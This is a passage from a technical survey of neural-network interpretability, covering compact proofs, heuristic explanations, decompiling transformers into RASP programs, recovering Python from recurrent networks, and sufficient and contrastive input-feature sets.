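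The diagrams can also provide minimal sufficient sets, which are small groups of pixels that guarantee a prediction. For one picture of a 0, three white pixels were enough. Shi and colleagues kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified the picture as a 0. The three-pixel rule was short and described the network exactly, and it showed that the network's classification had little to do with the shape of a zero.

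Converting even one neuron with a step activation into an ordinary decision diagram is NP-hard. If the weights are whole numbers, the size of the diagram is at most proportional to the number of input features times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. In practice, weights have many decimal places, and scaling them up to whole numbers makes that sum huge. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of precision on single neurons that distinguished 0 from 1. Average accuracy was around 97.8% with one-digit weights and 98.6% with two-digit weights. With five digits, all ten attempts to build a diagram ran out of memory. Much of an exact diagram's size can therefore come from decimal places that barely affect accuracy.

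Later work continued with binary networks. *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses decision diagrams to analyze them quantitatively, and *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) presents another way to build diagrams for neurons with step activations.

### Proofs about a network's accuracy

Shi and colleagues' diagrams were useful even though people could not easily read them. Some researchers go further and argue that an explanation can be written for a computer from the start. One test of such an explanation is whether it shortens a proof about the network.

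In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They studied how one network worked and confirmed that the others worked the same way. In each network, the attention layer gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They then used this account to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy.

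| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | about 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler lists | about 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | about 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The first proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists, so it requires no understanding of how the network works. The second uses the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related lists with four. The third replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations and assumes the worst possible effect from whatever they leave out.

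Shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the mechanism but gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter when the simplified account matched the network more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore recommend compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source, since the bound measures accuracy and proof length measures simplicity.

The method handles small errors poorly. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors do not build up from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how one could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that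 learns a network's internal features. Part of the error in such a proof comes from neurons that serve several features at once.

Even a tight bound would not explain an individual prediction. A guarantee of 95% accuracy does not show whether a particular answer is correct.

### Explanations written for an algorithm

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the network's behaviour. The center proposes heuristic explanations instead, which assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and can then be revised. Similarly, a person who knows of no pattern in the digits of π can reasonably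 guess, without proof, that a tenth of them are zeros.

The center compares explanations by adding up two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits. One is how many coincidences the explanation itself contains, and the other is how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation. Its example is a logical circuit with eight binary inputs that always outputs "true".

- Without an explanation, each of the 256 inputs could have given either output, so the surprise is 256 bits.
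- The last step of the circuit is an OR, which is true for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits, a total of about 107.
- One half of the circuit turns out to be the exact negation of the other. Checking this costs 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise, because "X or not X" is always true.

The best explanation does not require writing out X, which could be a long and unreadable formula. This is an advantage over writing out the network's whole rule, although the example was built to have a pattern that makes this possible.

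The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations of real networks. According to its *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and estimate some property of the network, such as how often it produces a catastrophic output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this probability, but an algorithm that is given the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

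The center conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The conjecture limits the explanation's length to a fixed multiple of the network's number of weights. It also requires the explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. The estimate must also follow from the network's structure. If the network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs for no known reason, the algorithm may not use those outputs to predict 1 on other inputs. The center has no formal definition of this last requirement.

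*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for one class of networks. Its algorithm starts with the distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm outperformed random sampling across a wide range of compute limits, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which matter most for safety. But these networks had random weights, so the result does not show that the method can handle the structure that training creates.

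Such an explanation would be no use to CK, but it could help a developer who wants to know how often a model will fail. In *AlgZoo*, the center describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

Its executive director, in *returning to arc*, says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, so that a training procedure could search for both. The director gives the second bet a less than even chance of being right.

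## Readable programs recovered from trained networks

Since the 1990s, researchers have turned some trained networks into formulas or programs that people can read. In 2026 they did this almost automatically for small transformers. It has not worked for a whole language model or image classifier.

KBANN, an early method by Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, started from rules written by experts, for example about how to recognise the start of a gene. It translated the rules into a network's weights, trained the network on examples and then turned the trained network back into corrected rules. These could include conditions such as "at least 3 of these 5", which would otherwise have to be written as long lists of ANDs. But the method relied on neurons roughly keeping the meanings the experts had given them, and neurons in a network trained from random weights have no such meanings.

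TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, ran the network on many artificial inputs and grew a decision tree that imitated the outputs. It needed no expert rules. The tree only approximated the network's behaviour and did not describe its internal workings. The method suited tables with a few dozen meaningful columns. For an image, the tree would test individual pixels, and an accurate tree would be too large to read.

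### A programming language for transformers

The most thorough recent work is by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small transformers in the usual way and recovered programs from them. RASP is a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. The new version, D-RASP, starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself, and has four main operations:

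- *select* gives every pair of positions a score, which might be high when both hold the same token;
- *aggregate* averages a variable over the positions so far, giving more weight to those with high scores;
- *element_wise_op* applies the same function separately at each position;
- *project* turns a variable into logits for the possible next tokens.

The first two operations together do the work of attention, and the third does the work of an MLP layer. If α(i, j) is the score for positions i and j, aggregating a variable w gives

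v(i) = Σ exp(α(i, j)) w(j) / Σ exp(α(i, j)),

where both sums run over the positions j up to i. When all the scores are equal, this is an ordinary average. Averaging the token variable in this way gives the share of each token in the text so far.

### From 16 million lines to three

The first step is an exact translation of the transformer into a D-RASP program. It assumes that layer normalisation, which rescales the transformer's activations according to how spread out they are, has the same effect as multiplying by fixed constants. Under this assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that any transformer of the same design as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs. The activations at each layer are then a sum of separate contributions, each of which can be traced back through attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) to the tokens,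 the positions or an earlier MLP layer. The program has a variable for each of these routes.

The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a transformer with four heads per layer, the number of variables rises from 2 to 20, then 200, then 2,000 by the start of the fourth layer. Each head in that layer needs a *select* line for every pair of variables, or 4 million lines. For a four-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, the full program has 16,201,616 lines.

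The second step shortens the program by intervention, which here means replacing a contribution with a constant. If the output barely changes, that contribution is unnecessary. A training procedure tests many such replacements at once and balances the program's length against its agreement with the network. It starts with connections between whole components and divides only the ones that remain into finer routes, so the computer never has to write out the full program.

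The program for finding the most frequent letter shrinks to three lines. It calculates each letter's share of the text so far and uses the shares as logits, so the most common letter gets the highest logit. The program recovered from a one-layer transformer trained on the same task shrinks from 56 lines to essentially the same program.

The remaining lines still contain tables of learned numbers or small learned functions. Where possible, the third step replaces these with primitives, which are simple operations from a library, such as "same token", "previous position" or "keep only the largest value". This worked for 34% of the *select* operations in the published programs, 30% of the *project* operations and 19% of the element-wise ones. For the others, a person has to work out the meaning from heatmaps or sample inputs, so the method produces short programs automatically but does not fully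 automate the explanation.

Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. This threshold is harder to meet on tasks with long answers, because one different token makes the whole answer count as a disagreement.

### A recovered program, line by line

One transformer learned which symbols may come next in a string of correctly nested brackets, at most four deep. The program recovered from it has four lines. One example input is a start marker followed by two opening brackets and one closing bracket.

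1. `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` calculates the share of each symbol. Here the start marker has 1/4, the opening bracket 2/4 and the closing bracket 1/4.
2. `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)` turns the shares into a score for each possible next symbol. An opening bracket gets a positive score if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker. A closing bracket gets one if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end of the string gets one if the numbers are equal.
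3. `logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))` passes on each score unchanged.
4. `prediction = sigmoid(logits1)` converts the scores into yes-or-no answers. Here both kinds of bracket may come next, but the string may not end.

The start marker appears exactly once, so its share works as a unit for counting. In the example, the difference between the brackets' shares is 1/4 and the limit is 4 × 1/4, so one bracket is open and four are allowed.

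The program agreed with the network on 99% of inputs. However, line 2 matched no primitive and remains a small learned function. Huang and colleagues inferred its three conditions from its outputs on sample inputs, so the conditions are a well-supported interpretation of the code rather than part of it.

In another program, which copies a string with no repeated tokens, primitives could replace every operation. The program records which token came before each position. It then finds the earlier position that came right after a previous occurrence of the current token, and outputs the token there. A model can complete "Aunt" with "Sally" this way. The program includes the attention step that attribution graphs leave out.

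### Which transformers have readable programs

The transformers learned from inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues then tested them on longer ones. The table shows one transformer for each of the 11 algorithmic tasks.

| Task | Network's accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Program's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of two digits | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent letter | 98.4% | 99% |
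| Three interleaved majority tasks | 97.9% | 97% |
| Reversing a string without repeats | 99.2% | 95% |
| Copying a string without repeats | 99.1% | 94% |
| Counting from one number to another | 94.8% | 92% |
| Copying a string without repeated pairs | 99.7% | 91% |
| Sorting numbers | 100% | 90% |
| Parity | 63.2% | no program found |
| Copying a string with repeats | 0% | no program found |
| Binary addition | 0% | no program found |

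Replacing learned operations with primitives sometimes made a program less faithful to its transformer. Agreement fell from 92% to 80% in one program for the interleaved tasks and from 94% to 86% in one for counting. For both tasks, a program from a different transformer stayed above 90%.

The method also recovered programs for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) on which transformers handled longer inputs. It failed on all three languages where transformers did not handle longer inputs.

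This pattern supports an earlier conjecture that transformers handle longer inputs when their task has a short RASP program. A transformer that has learned a general procedure should be easy to decompile, but one that relies on shortcuts may have no short program. Decompilation may also fail because a transformer's errors on long inputs are too erratic for any short program to reproduce. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six transformers that were almost perfect up to length 50 but much worse on the longest inputs. When the program had to match the transformer only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six but not the others.

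A network may have a simple rule even when decompilation fails. One of the five exceptions was the language of strings without three zeros in a row. The transformer got every test string right, but the method could not replace its layer normalisation with constants. The method also failed for brackets nested up to 3 deep, although it worked for limits of 2, 4 and 12. A limit of 3 is no harder to describe than the others, so the obstacle was the particular network trained on that task.

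Programs can also make different networks easier to compare. Ten transformers were trained from different random starting points to find the most frequent letter. After pruning, they had seven different circuits among them, but all ten gave the same program. A program does not specify which layer or head carries out each step, so some rival circuits of the kind Méloux and colleagues counted could be the same program running in different layers or heads. For other tasks, though, different starting points led to as many as four programs.

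### Python programs from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, recovered Python code from recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, assumes that a network working through a list keeps only a limited number of distinct internal states. If hᵢ is the state after item xᵢ, and yᵢ is the output, then

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. It simplifies the weights, groups similar states together and tries to label the groups with bits or whole numbers. It then turns the functions f and g into lookup tables and searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

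For binary addition, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight groups, which represent two bits. One bit is the current digit of the sum and the other is the carry. If b is the carry and c and d are the next two digits to add, the recovered program calculates

new digit = b XOR c XOR d, new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

This is the method taught in schools. Michaud and colleagues also used a program checker to prove that the code correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof does not cover the network itself, for which the evidence comes from test samples.

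Simplifying a network's weights can make the program recovered from it readable. The first code recovered from a network that added the last five numbers in a list contained unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. After the weights were simplified, the code computed the same function by just storing the last five numbers and adding them.

MIPS found a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks, most of them on lists of 10 or 20 items. Michaud and colleagues had excluded tasks that the networks did not learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to recover a program from it. Some networks had noisy states, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup tables. Others stored information as continuous quantities, which do not fall into separate groups.

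MIPS succeeded on parity and binary addition, where the RASP method found nothing, but failed on majority and balanced brackets, where the RASP method did well. A recurrent network can track parity by flipping one bit whenever it reads a 1, while a transformer can easily average over a string. Whether a network has a readable program therefore depends partly on its architecture and on the language chosen for the program. For example, parity needs a huge formula when written with ANDs and ORs, but only one short line inside a loop.

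### Checking every step of an interpretation

Both methods test the finished program mainly by its outputs. Palumbo and colleagues use stricter tests that also compare intermediate steps. They applied these tests to a transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each puzzle has ten conditions, such as "x0 is true or x2 is false", on up to five true-or-false variables. The transformer must determine whether all ten conditions can be true at once. The researchers generated two million puzzles, half of them solvable, and used 60% for training.

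The transformer has two blocks, each with attention and an MLP. Palumbo and colleagues found that the first block identifies the ten conditions, and the second tests different combinations of values for the variables. They interpreted the first block by studying its attention patterns. Those patterns were not enough to explain the second, so they fitted decision trees to describe what it computes.

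Their tests require a function αᵢ that translates the activations after step i into symbols, and another that translates symbols back into activations. One of the four axioms is

Pr[αᵢ(activations after the network's first i steps) = result of the interpretation's first i steps] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ε is the permitted error rate, which Palumbo and colleagues estimate from the share of test puzzles where the two sides differ. The other three axioms set the same limit for single steps and for replacing parts of the network with the interpretation. They present evidence that their account of the 2-SAT transformer satisfies all four axioms.

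The account also shows a limit of what the network learned. Five variables have only 32 combinations, so trying them is feasible, but each extra variable doubles the number. Computer scientists know much faster methods for large 2-SAT puzzles. Someone who saw only the transformer's correct answers could not tell which method it was using.

### Programs written by AI agents

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of a small working network without training it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these experiments and then tried the reverse task. They gave two AI agents, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a network that Astra had written to play a small version of the video game Breakout. The agents were allowed to analyse the weights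 with Python but not to run the network or simulate the game.

Within about six minutes, each agent wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both agents, two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. This matched the design Astra described when it wrote the network.

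This result is the most faithful, but the network was unusually easy to read because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero and its neurons worked like on-off switches. A network trained to play the same game uses nearly all its weights, most of them small.

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of networks they had trained on three less familiar games. Astra reliably identified where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. For a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but described catching a mole as stepping on it, when the player had to stand there and choose a separate action. Astra had no tools in this test, so the contrast with Breakout does not show how well an agent with Python would do on a trained network.

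Other agents study language models, but they do not produce programs that compute the model's output. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that propose several meanings for an internal feature and test them on new prompts, which gives better descriptions than a single guess. Barez and colleagues add that tools for inspecting activations have not yet clearly improved such agents' results over studying behaviour alone.

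### What is missing for language and vision

These successes all involve small networks and tasks with exact rules. In most cases, the researchers also knew which variables to look for, such as tokens, positions, bits or places on a game board. *Decompiling Transformers*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, limits its claim to small models and simple tasks.

Vocabulary size is one obstacle to recovering readable programs from language models. In the sorting program, a single *select* operation contains a table comparing every token with every other. With about 150 tokens, the table has more than 22,000 entries, and its pattern is visible in a heatmap. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the same table would have about 2.5 billion entries. A readable version would need to group tokens by meaning or grammar, and someone would have to find the right groups.

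Scale is another obstacle. Huang and colleagues' formula for counting lines gives about 6 × 10³² lines for an exact translation of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pruning avoids writing them all out, but it helps only if a small part of the program is enough. Huang and colleagues think this is unlikely for a whole language model, because the training text requires so much varied knowledge of grammar and the world. They find it more plausible that a language model contains short programs for particular tasks. Real language models contain attention heads that work like the copying program, but nobody has yet used this method to extract a program from such a model.

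Layer normalisation may be less of a problem, since other researchers have retrained GPT-2 models to perform almost as well without it. Many newer models also represent positions differently from GPT-2, so the translation would need to be adapted.

A readable program for images would need correctly labelled internal features as its variables instead of pixels, and those features are missing. There may also be no short procedure to recover. People can write down rules for sorting numbers, but nobody has written a short set of rules that recognises dogs as well as a trained network does.

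### Networks designed to be readable

A different remedy is to build a network whose rule people can read from the start. This avoids having to recover a program but does not explain the networks already in use. It also usually makes the network less capable or increases the computing power it needs. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, for example, need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability.

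Goworek and colleagues measured an extreme case of this loss of accuracy. They asked Astra to write the weights of networks that recognise handwritten digits. Astra assigned the neurons understandable functions, such as detecting strokes and loops, but the networks averaged only 49.6% accuracy. A network of the same size reached 96.7% after ordinary training, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%. Astra had not seen the training images, so part of the gap comes from missing data rather than readability.

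In a logic-gate network, each neuron is a logic gate with two inputs, such as AND or OR, and training on data selects which gate to use. The trained network is already an exact logical formula. In 2024, Felix Petersen and colleagues, whose main aim was speed, reached 86.29% accuracy with such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best ordinary networks exceed 99%. Even at this lower accuracy, their network had 61 million gates, which made the formula far too long to read.

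Gabriele Ciravegna and colleagues designed logic-explained networks to produce short formulas instead. The inputs are concepts that people already understand, such as "has a red beak", and training encourages each prediction to depend on only a few of them. A birdwatcher might be able to check the resulting rule, but it will be less accurate if it leaves out concepts that matter. For photographs, another network must first recognise the concepts, and the formula does not explain how that network recognises them.

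## Relevance as a set of inputs: what suffices and what would change the result

The simplest answer to the relevance question is a list of input features, such as "steady income and collateral" for the approved application (1, 1, 1). A feature can be on the list because it helps guarantee the approval, or because a different value would have led to a refusal. Answering the question requires neither a readable program nor access to the neurons.

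### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

A sufficient set is a set of input features that, held at their values, fix the prediction whatever the others are. In symbols, a set S is sufficient for the prediction f(x) if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible input z.

For (1, 1, 1), the set {x1, x2} is sufficient, because Φ approves every applicant who has a steady income and collateral. The set {x1, x3} is not sufficient, because Φ refuses a large loan to an applicant with a steady income but no collateral.

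A contrastive set is a set of input features that can change, with the rest held fixed, so that the prediction changes:

f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one input z.

For (1, 1, 1), both {x1} and {x2} are contrastive sets, since an applicant who lost either the income or the collateral would not get the loan. The set {x3} is not contrastive.

Adding input features never stops a set from being sufficient or contrastive, so researchers look for sets with no unnecessary features. A set is subset-minimal if dropping any member stops it from qualifying. It is smallest if no other qualifying set has fewer members. For example, Φ approves the application (1, 1, 0), a small loan to someone with income and collateral. This approval has two subset-minimal sufficient sets, {x3} and {x1, x2}, but only {x3} is smallest.

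One way to find a subset-minimal sufficient set is to start with all the input features and go through them one at a time, dropping each if those left are still sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) sets out this procedure for neural networks. For (1, 1, 0), it returns {x3} if it tries to drop x1 first, and {x1, x2} if it tries x3 first. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) notes that choosing a good order requires knowing which input features matter, which is what the explanation was meant to show. It also warns against dropping several input features at once because each can be dropped alone. In (1, 1, 0), the approval is still guaranteed after dropping only x1 or only x3, but not after dropping both.

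### How the two kinds of set determine each other

Every sufficient set shares at least one input feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise the whole contrastive set could change while the sufficient set stayed fixed, and this could overturn the prediction that the sufficient set guarantees. Conversely, if a set overlaps every contrastive set, holding it fixed guarantees the prediction, because any change that overturns the prediction must alter one of its members.

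| Application | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} |
| (1, 1, 0) | {x3}, {x1, x2} | {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved this duality in general. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive set, and the same is true with "sufficient" and "contrastive" swapped. An input feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. So the two definitions give the same relevant input features and differ only in how they group them. For (1, 1, 1), the size of the loan appears in neither column.

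Duality also lets us derive the smallest sufficient set from the contrastive sets. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding the contrastive sets first is often quicker.

Contrastive sets can also reveal missing sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues use a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, the tree predicts "read". They give {length, thread} as the only minimal sufficient set, but their tree predicts "read" for every short text by a known author, so {length, author} is also sufficient. Changing the length alone overturns the prediction, and so does changing the thread and the author together, so the contrastive sets are {length} and {thread, author}. Two minimal sets share an input with each of these, {length, thread} and {length, author}.

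### Why strict guarantees cover so much of the input

A strict guarantee must hold for every combination of values of the free input features. For an image, these combinations include random noise, pictures of other objects and patterns designed to fool the network. Boumazouza and colleagues note that even networks trained to resist such changes may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If freeing a few more pixels lets the prediction change, a sufficient set must contain nearly the whole image.

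Simple functions can also have large sufficient sets. Suppose a neuron is active when at least 501 of its 1,001 binary inputs are 1, and all of them are currently 1. A sufficient set needs 501 inputs, because the inputs outside the set could all be 0. But if each input outside the set is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, holding about 51 inputs at 1 keeps the neuron active 95% of the time. The strict definition requires about ten times as many because it also covers combinations that almost never occur.

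Strict sets are not always large: three pixels were enough for the handwritten zero in the experiments of Shi and colleagues.

With continuous input features, a sufficient set can also be too narrow, because it fixes features at exact values. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich et al.) gives an example with a small ReLU network whose three input features range from 0 to 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), holding x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 guarantees the class, but only along a line through the input space. The intervals 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4 guarantee the same class over a box, and the condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4 guarantees it over a still larger region. That condition is a partial rule, so it also partly answers the rule question.

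### Sets that are probably enough

Wäldchen and colleagues relax the guarantee. A set S is δ-relevant for the input x if

P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where the input features of y outside S are drawn uniformly at random. At δ = 1 this is the strict definition again. For (1, 1, 1), the probabilities come from counting rows of the truth table.

| Held at 1 | Matching rows | Rows with output 1 | Probability |
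|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| x1 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If δ is 0.9, the smallest δ-relevant set is {x1, x2}. If δ is 0.7, either x1 or x2 alone is enough. If δ is 0.6, the smallest set is empty, because Φ approves more than 60% of all applications. A useful δ therefore has to be higher than the share of all inputs that get the same prediction.

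Adding x3 to {x1} lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2. Relevance in this sense is therefore not monotone, meaning that a larger set can be worse than a smaller one. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) explain in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* that fixing another input feature changes both the denominator, which counts the matching rows, and the numerator, which counts those with the same prediction. Here, fixing x3 removes two rows, both approvals.

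This undermines the procedure of dropping one input feature at a time. With δ = 0.6, the procedure starts from all three features and tries dropping x1, x2 and x3 in that order. Dropping x1 or x2 leaves a probability of 1/2, which is too low. Dropping x3 works, so the procedure stops at {x1, x2}, although {x1} alone or the empty set would suffice. This cannot happen with strict guarantees, because removing features from an insufficient set never makes it sufficient.

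Izza and colleagues propose a monotone alternative, which limits the probability that a random input both agrees with x on S and gets a different prediction. For Φ, this probability is 3/8 for the empty set, 1/8 for {x1} and still 1/8 for {x1, x3}. The weakness of this measure is that a large S scores well whichever input features it contains, because a random input rarely agrees with x on many features. Any seven binary input features bring the probability below 1%, even if the classifier ignores all seven.

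The problem also disappears for global explanations. Bassan and colleagues prove that the probability of keeping the prediction, averaged over all inputs, never falls as the set of fixed inputs grows. For Φ, the average is 17/32 with nothing fixed, 9/16 with x1 fixed and 13/16 with x3 fixed. So the size of the loan is the best single guide to Φ's decisions in general, although it counted against this approval.

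### The trade-off between size and distortion

Many networks return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. For these, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, measure how much the score changes on average when random values replace everything outside S:

D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²].

They then ask for the smallest set that keeps this distortion within a limit ε:

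R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }.

The terms "rate" and "distortion" come from data compression, where a shorter file (a lower rate) means a less accurate reconstruction (more distortion). Here the relevant input features correspond to the compressed file. If outputs are only 0 or 1, a set is δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2. For the input (1, 1, 1), R(ε) is 2 for distortion limits ε below 1/8, 1 from 1/8 to just below 3/16, and 0 from 3/16 upwards.

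Searching through all sets of pixels is not feasible, so Macdonald and colleagues let each pixel be partly relevant. A weight sᵢ between 0 and 1 mixes the original pixel with a random one, giving yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ. They then use an optimiser to search for weights that make D(s) + λ(s₁ + … + s_d) small, where λ controls how heavily relevance is penalised. The weights give each pixel a relevance score instead of selecting a set. On two image collections the method beat established ones, especially when few pixels counted as relevant. This is partly expected, because the comparison used the same trade-off that the method optimises.

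### What replaces the rest of the input

The definition of D(S) does not specify the distribution of the random values, and this choice can determine the answer. Suppose 99% of loan applications are for small loans, while income and collateral remain evenly split. Φ then approves 99.25% of applications. So with δ = 0.95, the empty set is enough to explain the approval of (1, 1, 1), even though this applicant asked for a large loan and is being compared almost entirely with applicants for small ones.

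Filling the rest of an image with uniform random values surrounds the chosen pixels with static. Such images are unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so its response to them may reveal little about how it processes photographs. The values can instead come from real images, in two ways. The first is to fill the gaps from other images regardless of the chosen pixels, which can put a cat's ear in the middle of a bus. The second is to use only images that agree with the chosen pixels. These images are all natural, but in a finite collection probably no other image matches even a few dozen pixels exactly. That leaves only the original image, so the probability is 1 whatever the chosen pixels show.

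A third choice is to let the other pixels vary only slightly. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues allow changes up to a distance ε from the original input. This avoids inputs that look like static or collages, but it answers a narrower question: which pixels must stay fixed so that small changes to the others don't change the prediction. If no change within ε alters the prediction, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no pixels.

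Some methods use a single replacement instead of a distribution. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) blurs everything outside the chosen regions and requires the network's score to stay at or above 90% of the original. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) sets the other pixels to one masking colour. Its tool, ReX, explains the classification of a photograph as "ladybug" with 0.03% of the image, which is about 15 pixels at the common input size of 224 by 224.

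Those pixels are sufficient only in the sense that the network still classifies the image as a ladybug when every other pixel is blank. Nobody has shown that they would be enough against a different background, and a person would probably not recognise a ladybug in them. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) compares such pixel sets across 15 image classifiers and notes that many are so small that their value to a human is unclear. For one picture of a seashell, ResNet152 needed very few pixels, and they were in a completely different part of the image from those the other networks needed.

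The same problem appears in Φ. If the masking value is 0, masking all of (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), for which Φ also outputs approval. The empty set passes the test because the zeros introduced by masking themselves lead to approval.

### Actual causes of a classification

ReX builds on Halpern and Pearl's definition of causes. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of variables X with its actual values is an actual cause of an outcome if:

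- the variables have those values and the outcome occurs;
- some other values for X would prevent the outcome, possibly while certain other variables are held at their actual values;
- no smaller part of X meets these conditions.

If the input features do not influence one another, the actual causes of a prediction are exactly its minimal contrastive sets. For the input (1, 1, 1), these are {x1} and {x2}.

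Chockler and colleagues treat a classifier as a causal model with one step, from the pixels to the output, so they do not need access to the neurons. They rank pixels by responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other pixels that must change along with this one to overturn the classification. A pixel has responsibility 1 if changing it alone overturns the classification, and 0 if it never contributes. In the application (1, 1, 0), each of the three input features has responsibility 1/2, because one other feature must change along with it.

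ReX estimates responsibility without trying every set of pixels. It divides the image at random into four rectangles, masks them in every combination and checks which masked images keep their classification. It then keeps dividing the important rectangles until they have fewer than 10 pixels, and averages the results over 20 different starting divisions. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the network gives the original classification. The resulting set may not be quite minimal.

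Chockler and colleagues applied the same last step to the pixel rankings of other tools, including LIME and Grad-CAM, which locates important regions from a late layer of the network. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet picture that each ranking needed.

| Network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

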